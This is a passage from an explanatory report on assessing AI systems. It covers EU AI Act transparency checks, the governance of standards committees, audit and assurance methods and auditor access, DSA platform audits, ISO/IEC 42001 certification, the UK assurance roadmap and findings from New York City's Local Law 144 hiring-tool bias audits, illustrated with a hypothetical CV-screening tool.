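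The check on explanations has no pass mark, so the provider of the CV tool would have to set one. In the table below, the legal phrase comes from the Act and the check from Buscemi and colleagues. The rest is invented.

| Step | For the CV tool |
|---|---|
| Legal phrase | "Sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately |
| Check | The tool gives understandable explanations of its scores, using a recognised technique |
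| Criterion | In at least 90 per cent of cases, the main reason given is the factor that lowered the score most |
| Test method | Take 200 low-scoring CVs, replace each factor in turn with the average for all applicants, and score the CV again |
| Evidence | A dated report with the model version, the CVs, the settings and every score |
| Verdict | The main reason is correct for 186 CVs (93 per cent), so the tool passes |

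Another assessor could repeat this test and get the same result, which is a big improvement on arguing about what "sufficiently" means. However, much of the judgement now goes into choosing the criterion and the method.

Suppose the second assessor replaces each factor with the average for people returning to work after a break. Employment gaps now count for less, as in the earlier Shapley example, and the tool's main reason is correct for only 150 CVs, or 75 per cent, so the same tool fails. Article 13 does not determine which comparison is right. A harmonised standard could fix one for everybody, but assessors would then agree only because a committee had chosen for them.

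Setting the pass mark also involves a choice. Even in the successful test, the tool gave 14 people the wrong main reason. Whether that is tolerable depends on what those people lose as a result, and statisticians are no better placed than anyone else to decide that.

The provider could also dispute the check itself, because Article 13 may not require reasons for individual scores. Buscemi and colleagues present their breakdown as one workable interpretation and expect other interpretations to differ by sector and risk.

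A more serious gap is that none of the eight checks expressly requires anyone to find out whether deployers interpret the output correctly, which is the aim of Article 13. An assessor can confirm that the manual explains the scores in plain language without asking a recruiter what a score of 71 means. The assessor could easily give 50 recruiters the manual and a few sample rankings and count the misunderstandings. A transparency standard that included such a test would be closer to the wording of the law than one that only listed documents.

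### Should private committees decide?

JTC 21 could end up deciding how often a tool may give people the wrong reason, which is partly a question about their rights. Berendt and colleagues object to this, arguing that large companies dominate the drafting because they can afford to take part, while civil society groups and academics are too few and often have only observer status. They quote Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, who wrote that standardisation is "arguably where the real rulemaking in the AI Act will occur". They add that neither the European Parliament nor the member states can veto a standard.

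The Commission replies that translating law into technical specifications takes technical and industry expertise, and that companies are their main users. It also mentions safeguards, including that organisations representing small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and trade unions follow the work. The small-business body leads the group that drafted EN 18286. The consumer body, ANEC, has contributed to that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). National standards bodies appoint the experts, and anyone can take part in the public enquiry. Parliament and the member states can formally object once the Commission has cited a standard, but this is weaker than a veto because the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

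Accounts of who sits on the committee differ. According to a secondary report, *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which studies corporate lobbying, counted 143 members and classed 55 per cent as representing companies or consultancies, 16 per cent as academics and 9 per cent as civil society. The Commission cites a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Some of the difference may come from the categories, since a self-employed consultant could be classed as a consultancy or as an independent.

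Outsiders cannot settle the matter because the committee does not publish its members' affiliations. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) calls transparency a key principle of standard-setting and notes that it is part of the code of conduct for participants. Under the same code, participants are not to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

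EU case law treats a harmonised standard as part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, and the public has a right to read it. The Commission argues that drafts and minutes have no legal effect and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. In April 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* pointed out that the Court of Justice has not decided whether the public interest could outweigh those commercial interests.

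Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration by the Commission, which had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies to be more open. The finding leaves open whether private committees should be making such choices at all.

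The argument that companies should help set standards because of their expertise is fairly strong for matters such as log formats, where a badly informed rule could be unworkable. It is weaker for deciding how often explanations may give wrong reasons, because the people who receive those explanations have as much at stake as the companies. Publishing the committee members' affiliations and the minutes would sacrifice little expertise and would at least show who had argued for which figure.

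Supporters also value standards because experts can adapt them to new technology more easily than lawmakers can amend a statute. Experience with the AI Act so far suggests otherwise. EN 18286 took more than three years from the first request to its citation, whereas the EU proposed and published the amendments that postponed the duties in about eight months.

### What can a provider do in the meantime?

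The provider of the CV tool can already build its quality management system on EN 18286, but for Article 13 it has to choose its own criteria and be ready to defend them. If a provider has not applied harmonised standards, Annex IV of the Act requires it to describe in detail how it met the requirements. The table above, with real figures, would therefore be a sensible part of the technical documentation.

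EN ISO/IEC 12792 can help a provider organise the information, and the checks that Buscemi and colleagues propose can help find gaps in it. The enquiry drafts indicate what the final standards are likely to contain, though they may change. None of these documents gives the provider a presumption of conformity.

In February 2026 the Commission was also considering guidance to fill the gaps left by the missing standards. It had no plans to replace the standards with common specifications, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

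A careful provider would record which draft standard it used and why it chose each comparison and pass mark, and would keep the test CVs and scores for as long as data protection law allows. If the final standard requires a different comparison, the provider can then rerun its test on the same 200 CVs to see whether the tool still passes.

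## How does an independent audit or assurance engagement work?

An independent auditor comes from outside the provider but still needs criteria, so someone has to decide which applicants to compare a person with and how many wrong reasons to tolerate.

Suppose an employer uses the CV tool and writes to every rejected applicant with the main reason for her score. Several applicants complain that the reasons make no sense. No law requires the employer to have the letters audited, but it hires an accounting firm to check whether the reasons are correct.

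### Scope and criteria

The employer and the auditor first agree in writing on what the audit will cover, such as the 20,000 letters the employer sent between January and June. They also need to decide whether the auditor will examine an organisation, a model or a particular use of the model.

An audit of the organisation covers policies, responsibilities and records. The auditor could find out whether the provider has a procedure for testing the tool's explanations and whether staff follow it, but not whether the explanations are true. An audit of the model covers the software, so the auditor can test the tool's stated reasons by changing its inputs. An audit of a particular use covers this employer's use of the tool, including its applicants and letters.

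Only an audit of the use can test the explanation that an applicant received. The tool might correctly report that an employment gap lowered her score most, but the employer's letter software might then turn "employment gap" into "insufficient experience". The model would pass its audit even though the letter was wrong. An auditor still has to run the model to know what the letters should have contained, so the two audits often go together.

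The criterion could be the one suggested earlier for Article 13, that the main reason must be the factor that lowered the score most, compared with the average applicant. The auditor also needs a materiality threshold, the amount of error that would change the conclusion. Here the two sides agree on 5 per cent of letters. They should agree before anyone sees results, because an employer that knew its error rate was 7 per cent would have a reason to prefer a threshold of 10 per cent.

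### Evidence

Many assurance engagements follow ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of past financial information. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) lists the techniques that the standard takes from financial auditing. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the auditor can inspect the documentation, observe a recruiter preparing the letters to applicants and question the engineers who built the tool. The auditor can also ask applicants for the letters they received, to confirm that the employer's copies are genuine, or repeat the ranking independently, which auditors call re-performance.

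Re-performance matters most for explanations. If the engineers believe a false explanation of their model, the auditor will find it in the documentation and in every interview.

Solarova and colleagues object that these techniques suit systems that stay the same, such as ledgers and approval procedures. An auditor who finds that an approval procedure works in June can reasonably assume that it worked in January, unless somebody changed it. The auditor can't assume this about a CV tool that its provider retrains every month. To reach a conclusion about all six months, the auditor needs the old versions of the tool, or logs good enough to replace them.

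### How much access does an auditor need?

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude about explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Submit altered CVs and compare the scores | That a stated reason is wrong, or that it does affect the score; not that no errors exist elsewhere |
| Documents, data and logs | Trace design choices and reconstruct past decisions | Whether the company followed its own method, and what the tool did on a given day if the logs are complete |
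| Model internals | Measure and alter what the model computes; search systematically for inputs that make it fail | Sometimes what produced a score; stronger evidence that a particular fault is absent |
| Staff | Ask why they made certain choices and watch them work | What people believe the tool does, which other evidence has to confirm |

Companies usually prefer to give auditors access only to a system's outputs. While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) quote this claim, call it unsubstantiated, and give several reasons why outputs are not enough.

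Auditors can test only a tiny share of the inputs a system could receive, so an audit that finds no failures proves little, especially about failures that only unusual inputs trigger. Outputs also don't show which part of a system produced them. For example, the CV tool might mark down CVs that contain the word "women's" and then correct the scores in a final step that evens out selection rates. The outputs would look balanced until somebody removed that step. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also adjust the system's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

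An auditor with access to the model's internals can look for the fault directly. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. If a separate program cannot tell from the model's internal state whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is better evidence that the model does not adapt to their politics than any number of sample conversations. An auditor could run the same test for applicants' sex in the CV tool. The test is more informative when it finds nothing, because a model can represent an applicant's sex without using it. However, the program may also find nothing because it is too weak to detect what the model represents.

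Documents help the auditor decide what to test. For example, if the provider's records show that the recruiters who rated the training CVs all worked for banks, the auditor would want to test the system on CVs from nurses and teachers.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs, at minimum, access to the system's outputs. Testing outputs gives concrete evidence about the particular system, works for every type of model and carries less risk than deeper access. The paper also argues that the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice, but this is true only if the company lets the auditor test the version it actually uses.

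The access an auditor needs depends on the conclusion the auditor wants to reach, and the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. An auditor can often refute an explanation from outputs alone. Solarova and colleagues describe research on TikTok in which the app gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. The researchers could tell this was false without access to TikTok's code, but they would have needed far more access to find out why the app chose those videos. Casper and colleagues sensibly want every audit report to disclose what access the auditor had.

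Companies object that deeper access could leak trade secrets or the model itself, and that a leaked model could endanger the public if misused. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors test the model on the company's servers without being able to copy it, or in a secure room on the company's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors into nuclear facilities. Confidentiality contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, which are routine in financial auditing, would add legal protection. Casper and colleagues also point out that AI companies regularly recruit one another's researchers, so a company's own staff may be more likely than auditors to pass on what they know.

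This answers much of the objection, but remote access remains a technical problem. An auditor could reconstruct the model from some combinations of internal measurements, so somebody has to rule on requests that the company considers dangerous. The CV tool's logs also contain applicants' personal data, which the employer cannot hand over without a legal basis. Besides protecting its secrets, a company may want to avoid a thorough audit because it could expose poor performance and lead to lawsuits.

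### What can an auditor learn from 59 letters?

To check one letter, the auditor has to rerun the applicant's case on the right version of the tool. Checking all 20,000 letters this way would be expensive, so the auditor draws 59 at random and finds no wrong reasons in them.

If 5 per cent of all the letters were wrong, each letter drawn would have a 95 per cent chance of being right. The chance that all 59 were right would be:

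0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

Because this is less than 0.05, the auditor can reject an error rate of 5 per cent or more at 95 per cent confidence. With 58 letters the figure would be 0.051, so 59 is the smallest sufficient sample. The confidence level describes how reliable the method is over repeated samples. If at least 5 per cent of letters were wrong, an auditor would draw a sample of 59 with no errors less than one time in twenty.

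| True share of wrong letters | Chance that 59 letters show no error | Clean sample needed to reject this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 29 |
| 5% | 4.8% | 59 |
| 2% | 30% | 149 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |

A clean sample of 59 is therefore quite compatible with an error rate of 1 per cent, which would mean that 200 of the 20,000 applicants received a wrong reason. The sample size of 59 also assumes that the auditor finds no wrong letters. An auditor who wants to allow for one and still reject a 5 per cent error rate has to plan for 93 letters from the start.

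Errors can also cluster. Suppose the software misreads every two-column CV, and the 400 applicants who sent one, 2 per cent of the total, all get a wrong reason. There is a 30 per cent chance that the sample will include none of them. An auditor who suspects a problem with page layouts can draw a separate sample of two-column CVs, where even one letter would reveal the fault. It is harder to catch errors that affect a group nobody has thought to check.

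A larger sample does not help if the auditor's check cannot detect false explanations. If the auditor only compares each letter with the reason stored in the tool's log, all 59 will match even if the tool's explanation method is wrong every time. At an error rate of 5 per cent, a check that catches half of all false explanations would still have a 22 per cent chance of finding none in 59 letters. The auditor would need 119 letters to get back to 95 per cent confidence.

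### Findings and conclusion

Before reporting an error, an auditor normally raises it with the company, which may be able to show that the auditor used the wrong version of the tool. The auditor then compares the errors that remain with the materiality threshold and writes a conclusion. The wording of the conclusion depends on the level of assurance.

**Reasonable assurance** is the higher level. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for audits of large online platforms, defines it as "high but not absolute" and gives no percentage. Reasonable assurance rests on the auditor's judgement of all the evidence, so it is not equivalent to 95 per cent confidence in one test. The conclusion is a positive statement, which for the letters might read, "In our opinion, the main reasons given to rejected applicants from January to June were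 correct in all material respects."

**Limited assurance** involves less work, often mainly interviews and analysis of documents, and leaves a greater risk that the auditor has missed something. The conclusion takes a negative form: "Based on the work we performed, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the main reasons were not correct in all material respects." This means only that the auditor did not come across a problem, though a hurried reader could confuse it with the positive conclusion of a reasonable assurance engagement. Its value depends on how hard the auditor looked, so readers need the description of the work to judge it.

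The employer's contract with the auditor decides who may read the report. In a voluntary audit like this one, the employer could publish all of it, quote one favorable sentence if the contract allows, or keep it private. Nobody can force the employer to correct the letters based on the audit alone, but a rejected applicant's lawyer would want to see a report that the employer had ignored.

### Yearly audits of large online platforms

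Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter in *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The audit covers all their duties under the Act's third chapter. These include Article 27, which requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see, and why some parameters matter more than others.

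The platform checks that the auditor meets the Act's rules on independence and expertise. The two then sign an agreement that lists every duty to be audited, the timetable and a procedure for resolving disputes. Before the work begins, the platform must describe its internal controls, explain its algorithms and hand over the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can then demand any data necessary for the audit, including personal data, and access to staff, premises, IT systems and test environments. If the platform supplies a misleading test environment, the rules treat it as a misstatement, like a false figure in a document.

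The auditor bases the criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. Chapman (2025), in *From Ambiguity to Accountability*, found that these benchmarks differed considerably between platforms in the first round of audits. For example, the Act requires users to have "directly and easily accessible" control over recommendations. Pinterest's benchmark included a control that users could reach with one click, while Snap's required only that the tools be available to all users. An auditor who finds a benchmark too weak can comment on it, but if the platform meets the benchmark, the conclusion may still be "positive with comments", which counts as compliance.

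For each duty, the auditor estimates three risks before choosing methods: that the platform breaks the rule, that the platform's own controls miss a misstatement, and that the audit misses it too. The auditor must always test the internal controls and analyse the evidence of compliance. Tests of the algorithm itself are compulsory only if the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers them necessary. The preamble, however, says that audits of algorithms should include tests, for instance in simulated environments. The auditor must also justify the size of any sample. The preamble suggests sampling separately from groups of users for whom the system personalises content differently, which would help detect errors concentrated in particular groups.

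Auditors have used very different kinds of evidence. According to Chapman, Facebook's auditor seems to have worked mainly from documents, Pinterest's looked at code, and YouTube's compared recommendations before and after changing a setting.

*X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), the accounting firm BDO's audit of the social network X, shows that an auditor can reach a positive conclusion about an explanation with little testing. The published version, which is partly redacted, describes two procedures for auditing X's duty to explain why its system suggests certain content. BDO asked about the documentation, then inspected the relevant section of the recommender system and the public documentation to check that they covered the most important criteria and the reasons for their importance. It concluded with reasonable assurance that X had complied "in all material respects". The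 published procedures do not mention comparing the explanation with what the system actually recommends, so a complete and clear explanation could pass such a check even if it did not describe the system faithfully.

The auditor reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty, and a single negative makes the overall opinion negative. The overall opinion can be misleading. For example, BDO gave X a negative overall opinion because it could not reach a conclusion on ten provisions that the Commission was investigating, and wrote that the opinion would otherwise have been "positive with comments". The DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) recounts that BDO had replaced an auditor whose first report on X was relatively critical.

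A platform that receives anything less than a "positive" opinion has one month from receiving the recommendations to adopt an implementation report, which sets out what it will do or justifies not following them. Google published such a report after the accounting firm EY completed its second annual audits in August 2025. The platform must also publish the audit report within three months, though it may remove confidential information. Not everyone can necessarily rely on a published audit report. For example, BDO intends its report only for X, the Commission and the national coordinator, and accepts responsibility only to X.

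Each audit covers the period starting where the last one ended, so that no time goes unexamined. The scope can grow from year to year. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that the 2025–2026 cycle adds the EU's code of conduct on disinformation.

### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and processes through which an organisation controls how it develops or uses AI. Certification is voluntary and applies to the organisation, so it can take place before or after any particular product is released. The certifier carries out an audit, but IEC (2025), one of the two bodies behind the standard, classes the whole activity as third-party conformity assessment.

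The provider of the CV tool would first agree with a certifier on which parts of its business the certificate will cover. A smaller scope is cheaper but may exclude the team that builds the tool, so a customer should check that the certificate covers that team. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general rules for certifying management systems, the initial audit has two stages. The auditors first review the documentation and the company's readiness, then examine whether staff do what the documents prescribe. If the company is certified, the certifier normally returns every year for a smaller surveillance audit and fully reassesses the company after three years.

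In July 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for certifiers of AI management systems, because a certifier used to auditing factories may know little about machine learning. The requirements cover impartiality, technical competence and experience. A binding annex on audit time should make it harder for certifiers to compete by offering very short audits. The standard also covers appeals, complaints and the suspension or withdrawal of certificates. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) gives the newness of the certification market as a reason for setting specific competence criteria.

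Because this audit examines the organisation, the auditors could find that the provider never checks its tool's explanations and ask it to start. They would not normally test whether the reason in a particular applicant's letter was true. The certificate also does not give the provider a presumption of conformity with the EU AI Act.

### The UK's assurance programme

The United Kingdom has no general requirement to audit AI systems, but the government is trying to improve the audits that companies buy voluntarily. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published in September 2025, identifies four problems in this market: uneven quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information and barriers to innovation.

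The department considered three ways to improve quality: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes that auditors use, and accrediting audit firms (ICAEW, *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*). According to the law firm Wiggin (2025), the government found the market too young for general requirements on firms, so it started with the profession. This is understandable, since an accreditation body would have to judge firms against methods that the field has not yet agreed on. But a buyer who wants the CV tool audited next month still has to assess the auditor's competence herself.

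*One year on*, by the trade association techUK, lists the four immediate actions that the roadmap promised: a consortium to build the profession, a framework of skills and competencies, a study of good practice in giving auditors access to information, and an innovation fund. BCS, the professional body for IT, now chairs the consortium. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, BCS also leads the work on professional standards, techUK leads the industry advisory group, and the National Physical Laboratory and the government's AI Security Institute are central to the work on measurement and innovation. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists a voluntary code of ethics and a map of the information that auditors need among the planned results.

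In September 2026, techUK held an event in London to mark the roadmap's first year. The roadmap's work on information access may matter most for explanations. Under the DSA, an auditor has a legal right to a platform's data, staff and test environments. A British auditor of the CV tool has only the access that the contract provides. If the employer hires the auditor, the provider that holds the model may not be a party to that contract.

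## What have legally required audits of algorithms found and missed?

New York City became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms when Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. The law requires employers to have their hiring tools audited, which is voluntary in Britain. The audits published since then show that some tools advance certain racial groups much less often than others. But few employers have published an audit, many audits lack data on applicants' race or sex, and the city has rarely enforced the law.

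### How does the law measure bias?

The duties fall on the employer, though most employers rent their tools from a provider. An independent auditor must examine the tool every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results on its website. The auditor calculates how people of each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two (such as Hispanic women) fare when the tool assesses them.

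The main statistic is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give a simple example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women:

selection rate for men = 50 / 100 = 0.5

selection rate for women = 40 / 100 = 0.4

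impact ratio for women = 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

This is exactly the threshold of the four-fifths rule, which US federal agencies use to spot possible discrimination. If the tool had advanced 39 women, the ratio would have been 0.78, and the agencies would generally have regarded that as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces many workplace discrimination laws, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", so a ratio above or below 0.8 does not settle whether an employer broke the law.

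Local Law 144 doesn't use the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaching this law, although it might well be breaching others. The law also requires only statistics about outcomes, so an employer can comply without explaining any individual decision.

For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scored above the median for the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this cannot reliably detect bias because it ignores differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They object for the same reason to an earlier draft of the city's rules, which compared average scores. They worked for Holistic AI, a company that later produced a fifth of the audit reports Gerchick and colleagues collected.

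An audit of the CV tool that uses the median score can miss a large disparity between men and women. Suppose that 200 men and 200 women apply, and that 100 of each score above the median. The audit counts everyone above the median as a success, so the impact ratio is 1, which indicates no disparity. But the recruiter reads only the top 30 CVs, and 24 of those are from men. The recruiter has therefore read the CVs of 12 per cent of the men and 3 per cent of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

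In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe building software for the firm Eticas.ai to carry out these audits. They list demographic coverage and data reliability among the matters that future laws should handle better. The current law covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool could reject every applicant over 50 and still have excellent ratios.

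### How many employers publish an audit?

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They looked for an audit report and for the notice that tells candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports a similarly low number, with 19 audits published in the law's first six months.

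The study can't show that about 95 per cent of employers broke the law, because the law doesn't cover every tool. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two employers use the same CV tool, the law may therefore require an audit from only one of them. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool is covered, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge that judgment.

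An employer may have published no audit because it does not use such a tool, has decided that the law does not cover its tool, has never heard of the law, or has an audit that it would rather not show anyone. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which the public cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. When they contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them.

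The sample consisted mostly of companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies. They may also have missed some documents. The researchers found two more audits by writing to employers, which suggests that an ordinary applicant would have trouble finding them too. The notices would have given an applicant little help, since only three mentioned the types of data the tool used.

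Employers also have a financial reason not to publish. The fine is up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts all year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8, and Wright and colleagues could not establish why.

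The published results probably make the tools look better than they are. Only nine of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, but auditors said in the companion interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Employers with poor results may be keeping them private. The researchers say their data are consistent with this explanation but do not prove it.

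Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes New York employers that avoided AI hiring tools altogether because of the law, even though nobody was enforcing it. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York. Whether applicants benefit may depend on whether the abandoned tool was more biased than the recruiters who replace it, and no law requires an audit of the recruiters.

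### What did the published audits report?

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool used for one type of job. The reports came from 31 organisations, including some providers that posted audits themselves. About 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies (the largest US companies by revenue) had an audit in this sample, although an industry report found that more than 98 per cent use software to track applicants. The law does not cover all such software, so the comparison suggests that the sample is small but does not show how many companies are breaking the rules.

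Of the 116 audits, 53 per cent included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together. In 41 per cent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of non-white applicants had a rate less than four-fifths of the rate for a group of white applicants. The other sets showed no clear pattern.

The later study's figure of 53 per cent is much higher than the earlier study's nine low ratios out of 386, partly because the later figure counts audits with at least one low ratio. One audit can contain more than 20 ratios, because it covers two sexes, seven racial or ethnic groups and their combinations. The later study also had many more audits.

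Some low ratios will be due to chance, especially in small groups. Suppose a tool advances half of all applicants and treats every group alike. In a group of 20, there is a 13 per cent chance that seven or fewer people advance, which would give a ratio of 0.7 or less. An audit with many small groups could easily contain one such result even if the tool is fair. The law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, which avoids some false alarms. But as a result, audits often give no ratio for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders, who then can't learn from them whether a tool works against their group.

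Auditors did not agree on how to calculate the ratio. The law compares each group with the most selected one, so the ratio should never exceed 1. Yet 54 per cent of the audits had at least one ratio above 1, generally because the auditor had chosen a different comparison group. Two employers' ratios may therefore not be comparable.

Some companies drew conclusions that the figures could not support. One provider wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

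### Pooled, invented and missing data

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, meaning records of how the tool had assessed real candidates. The law allows the auditor to pool these records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish a reassuring ratio based mostly on other employers' candidates.

Suppose two employers use the CV tool but set different cut-off scores. The large employer advances 450 of 900 men and 450 of 900 women, so its ratio is 1. The small one advances 20 of 100 men but only 8 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.4. Together they advance 470 of 1,000 men and 458 of 1,000 women, so the pooled ratio is 0.97. Both employers can post this figure, and the small employer's applicants will not learn that women there were less than half as likely as men to advance.

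Readers often could not tell from a report how much of the data came from the employer that had posted it. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports posted by different companies, which they call "silent duplicates". Reports by JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies on tools from the provider HireVue seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses. This may be legal, since the law permits pooling data, but the four reports then contain less evidence than a reader would expect.

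If there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, the auditor may use test data instead. About 16 per cent of the reports used test data. In one case, a random number generator produced the scores for made-up applicants. Because the real tool did not produce these scores, they would show no bias in the long run even if the tool were biased. In another case, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

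Missing demographic data is a more common problem. Applicants do not have to state their race or sex, and 83 per cent of the audits lacked this information for some applicants. Several lacked it for well over half. Auditors must report how many people they left out for this reason, but don't have to work out how much including those people could have changed the result.

Gerchick and colleagues did this themselves. If *a* is the number of women known to have applied, *s* the number of those who advanced and *x* the number of applicants of unknown sex, the true selection rate for women must lie between two limits:

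s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

Both limits assume that everyone of unknown sex was a woman. The lower limit assumes that none of them advanced, and the upper limit assumes that all of them did. Dividing each limit by the rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advanced, so the published ratio is 0.9. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. The women's rate is lowest if all 20 were women and none advanced, which gives 45 / 120 = 0.375 and a ratio of 0.375 / 0.5 = 0.75. It is highest if all 20 were women who advanced, which gives 65 / 120, or about 0.54, and a ratio of 1.08. The true ratio could therefore be above or below the four-fifths threshold. The table shows how this range changes with the amount of missing data, keeping the men's rate at 0.5.

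| Applicants of unknown sex | Range of the ratio if all of them were women | Range if half of them were women |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.75 to 1.08 | 0.82 to 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.45 to 1.45 | 0.60 to 1.27 |

When Gerchick and colleagues applied the first assumption to the published audits, 70 per cent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. On the milder assumption, that people who withhold their details have the same mix of sexes and races as people who give them, the figure was 28 per cent. Both figures are shares of individual ratios, and they show how many results are uncertain rather than how many tools discriminate. The first assumption is deliberately extreme, and the researchers think the second is unlikely to hold either, so the true figure is hard to estimate. A ratio of 0.9 with a lot of missing data is best treated as inconclusive.

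The audits also lacked simpler information. In 86 per cent of them, the researchers could not find the date on which the employer first used the tool, which the law requires the employer to disclose. In 62 per cent, they could not identify the job. Employers or auditors sometimes erased earlier results by posting a new audit at the same web address. The law requires a new audit every year that the tool remains in use, but for 25 reports from 2023, the researchers found only 13 successors from 2024.

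### Has the city enforced the law?

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) acts mainly on complaints. In its *Advocacy Testimony Impact of Automation Intro 1066*, DCWP reported that it had not received a significant number of complaints and described its approach as "education-first". It also called the subject "an issue area outside the scope of the agency", even though it is responsible for enforcing the law.

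The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined this record and published the results in December 2025. According to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the Comptroller called enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective".

State auditors tested the complaint system by calling 311, the city's public information line, about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and most were not recorded as complaints about hiring tools. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, one caller was told to complain to the employer that was allegedly breaking the law.

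The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply. A rejected applicant would need to know that a tool had ranked her before she could complain, and an employer that thinks the law doesn't apply to it won't send her the notice. She would then have to look for an audit, realise that not finding one might mean a violation, and reach the right department.

The Comptroller's staff also repeated DCWP's review of 32 companies and found at least 17 potential violations, where DCWP had found one instance of non-compliance. The potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. DCWP had not used its formal enforcement procedures or consulted the city's technology office, which could have supplied expertise.

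These 17 are only potential violations, since nobody has fully investigated them. But the 32 companies came from lists of published audits compiled by the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, where some of Gerchick's team work. The comparison therefore covers only employers that had published something, and leaves out the much larger number that had not. There could be far more violations across the city, or the law may not apply to many of the employers that published nothing.

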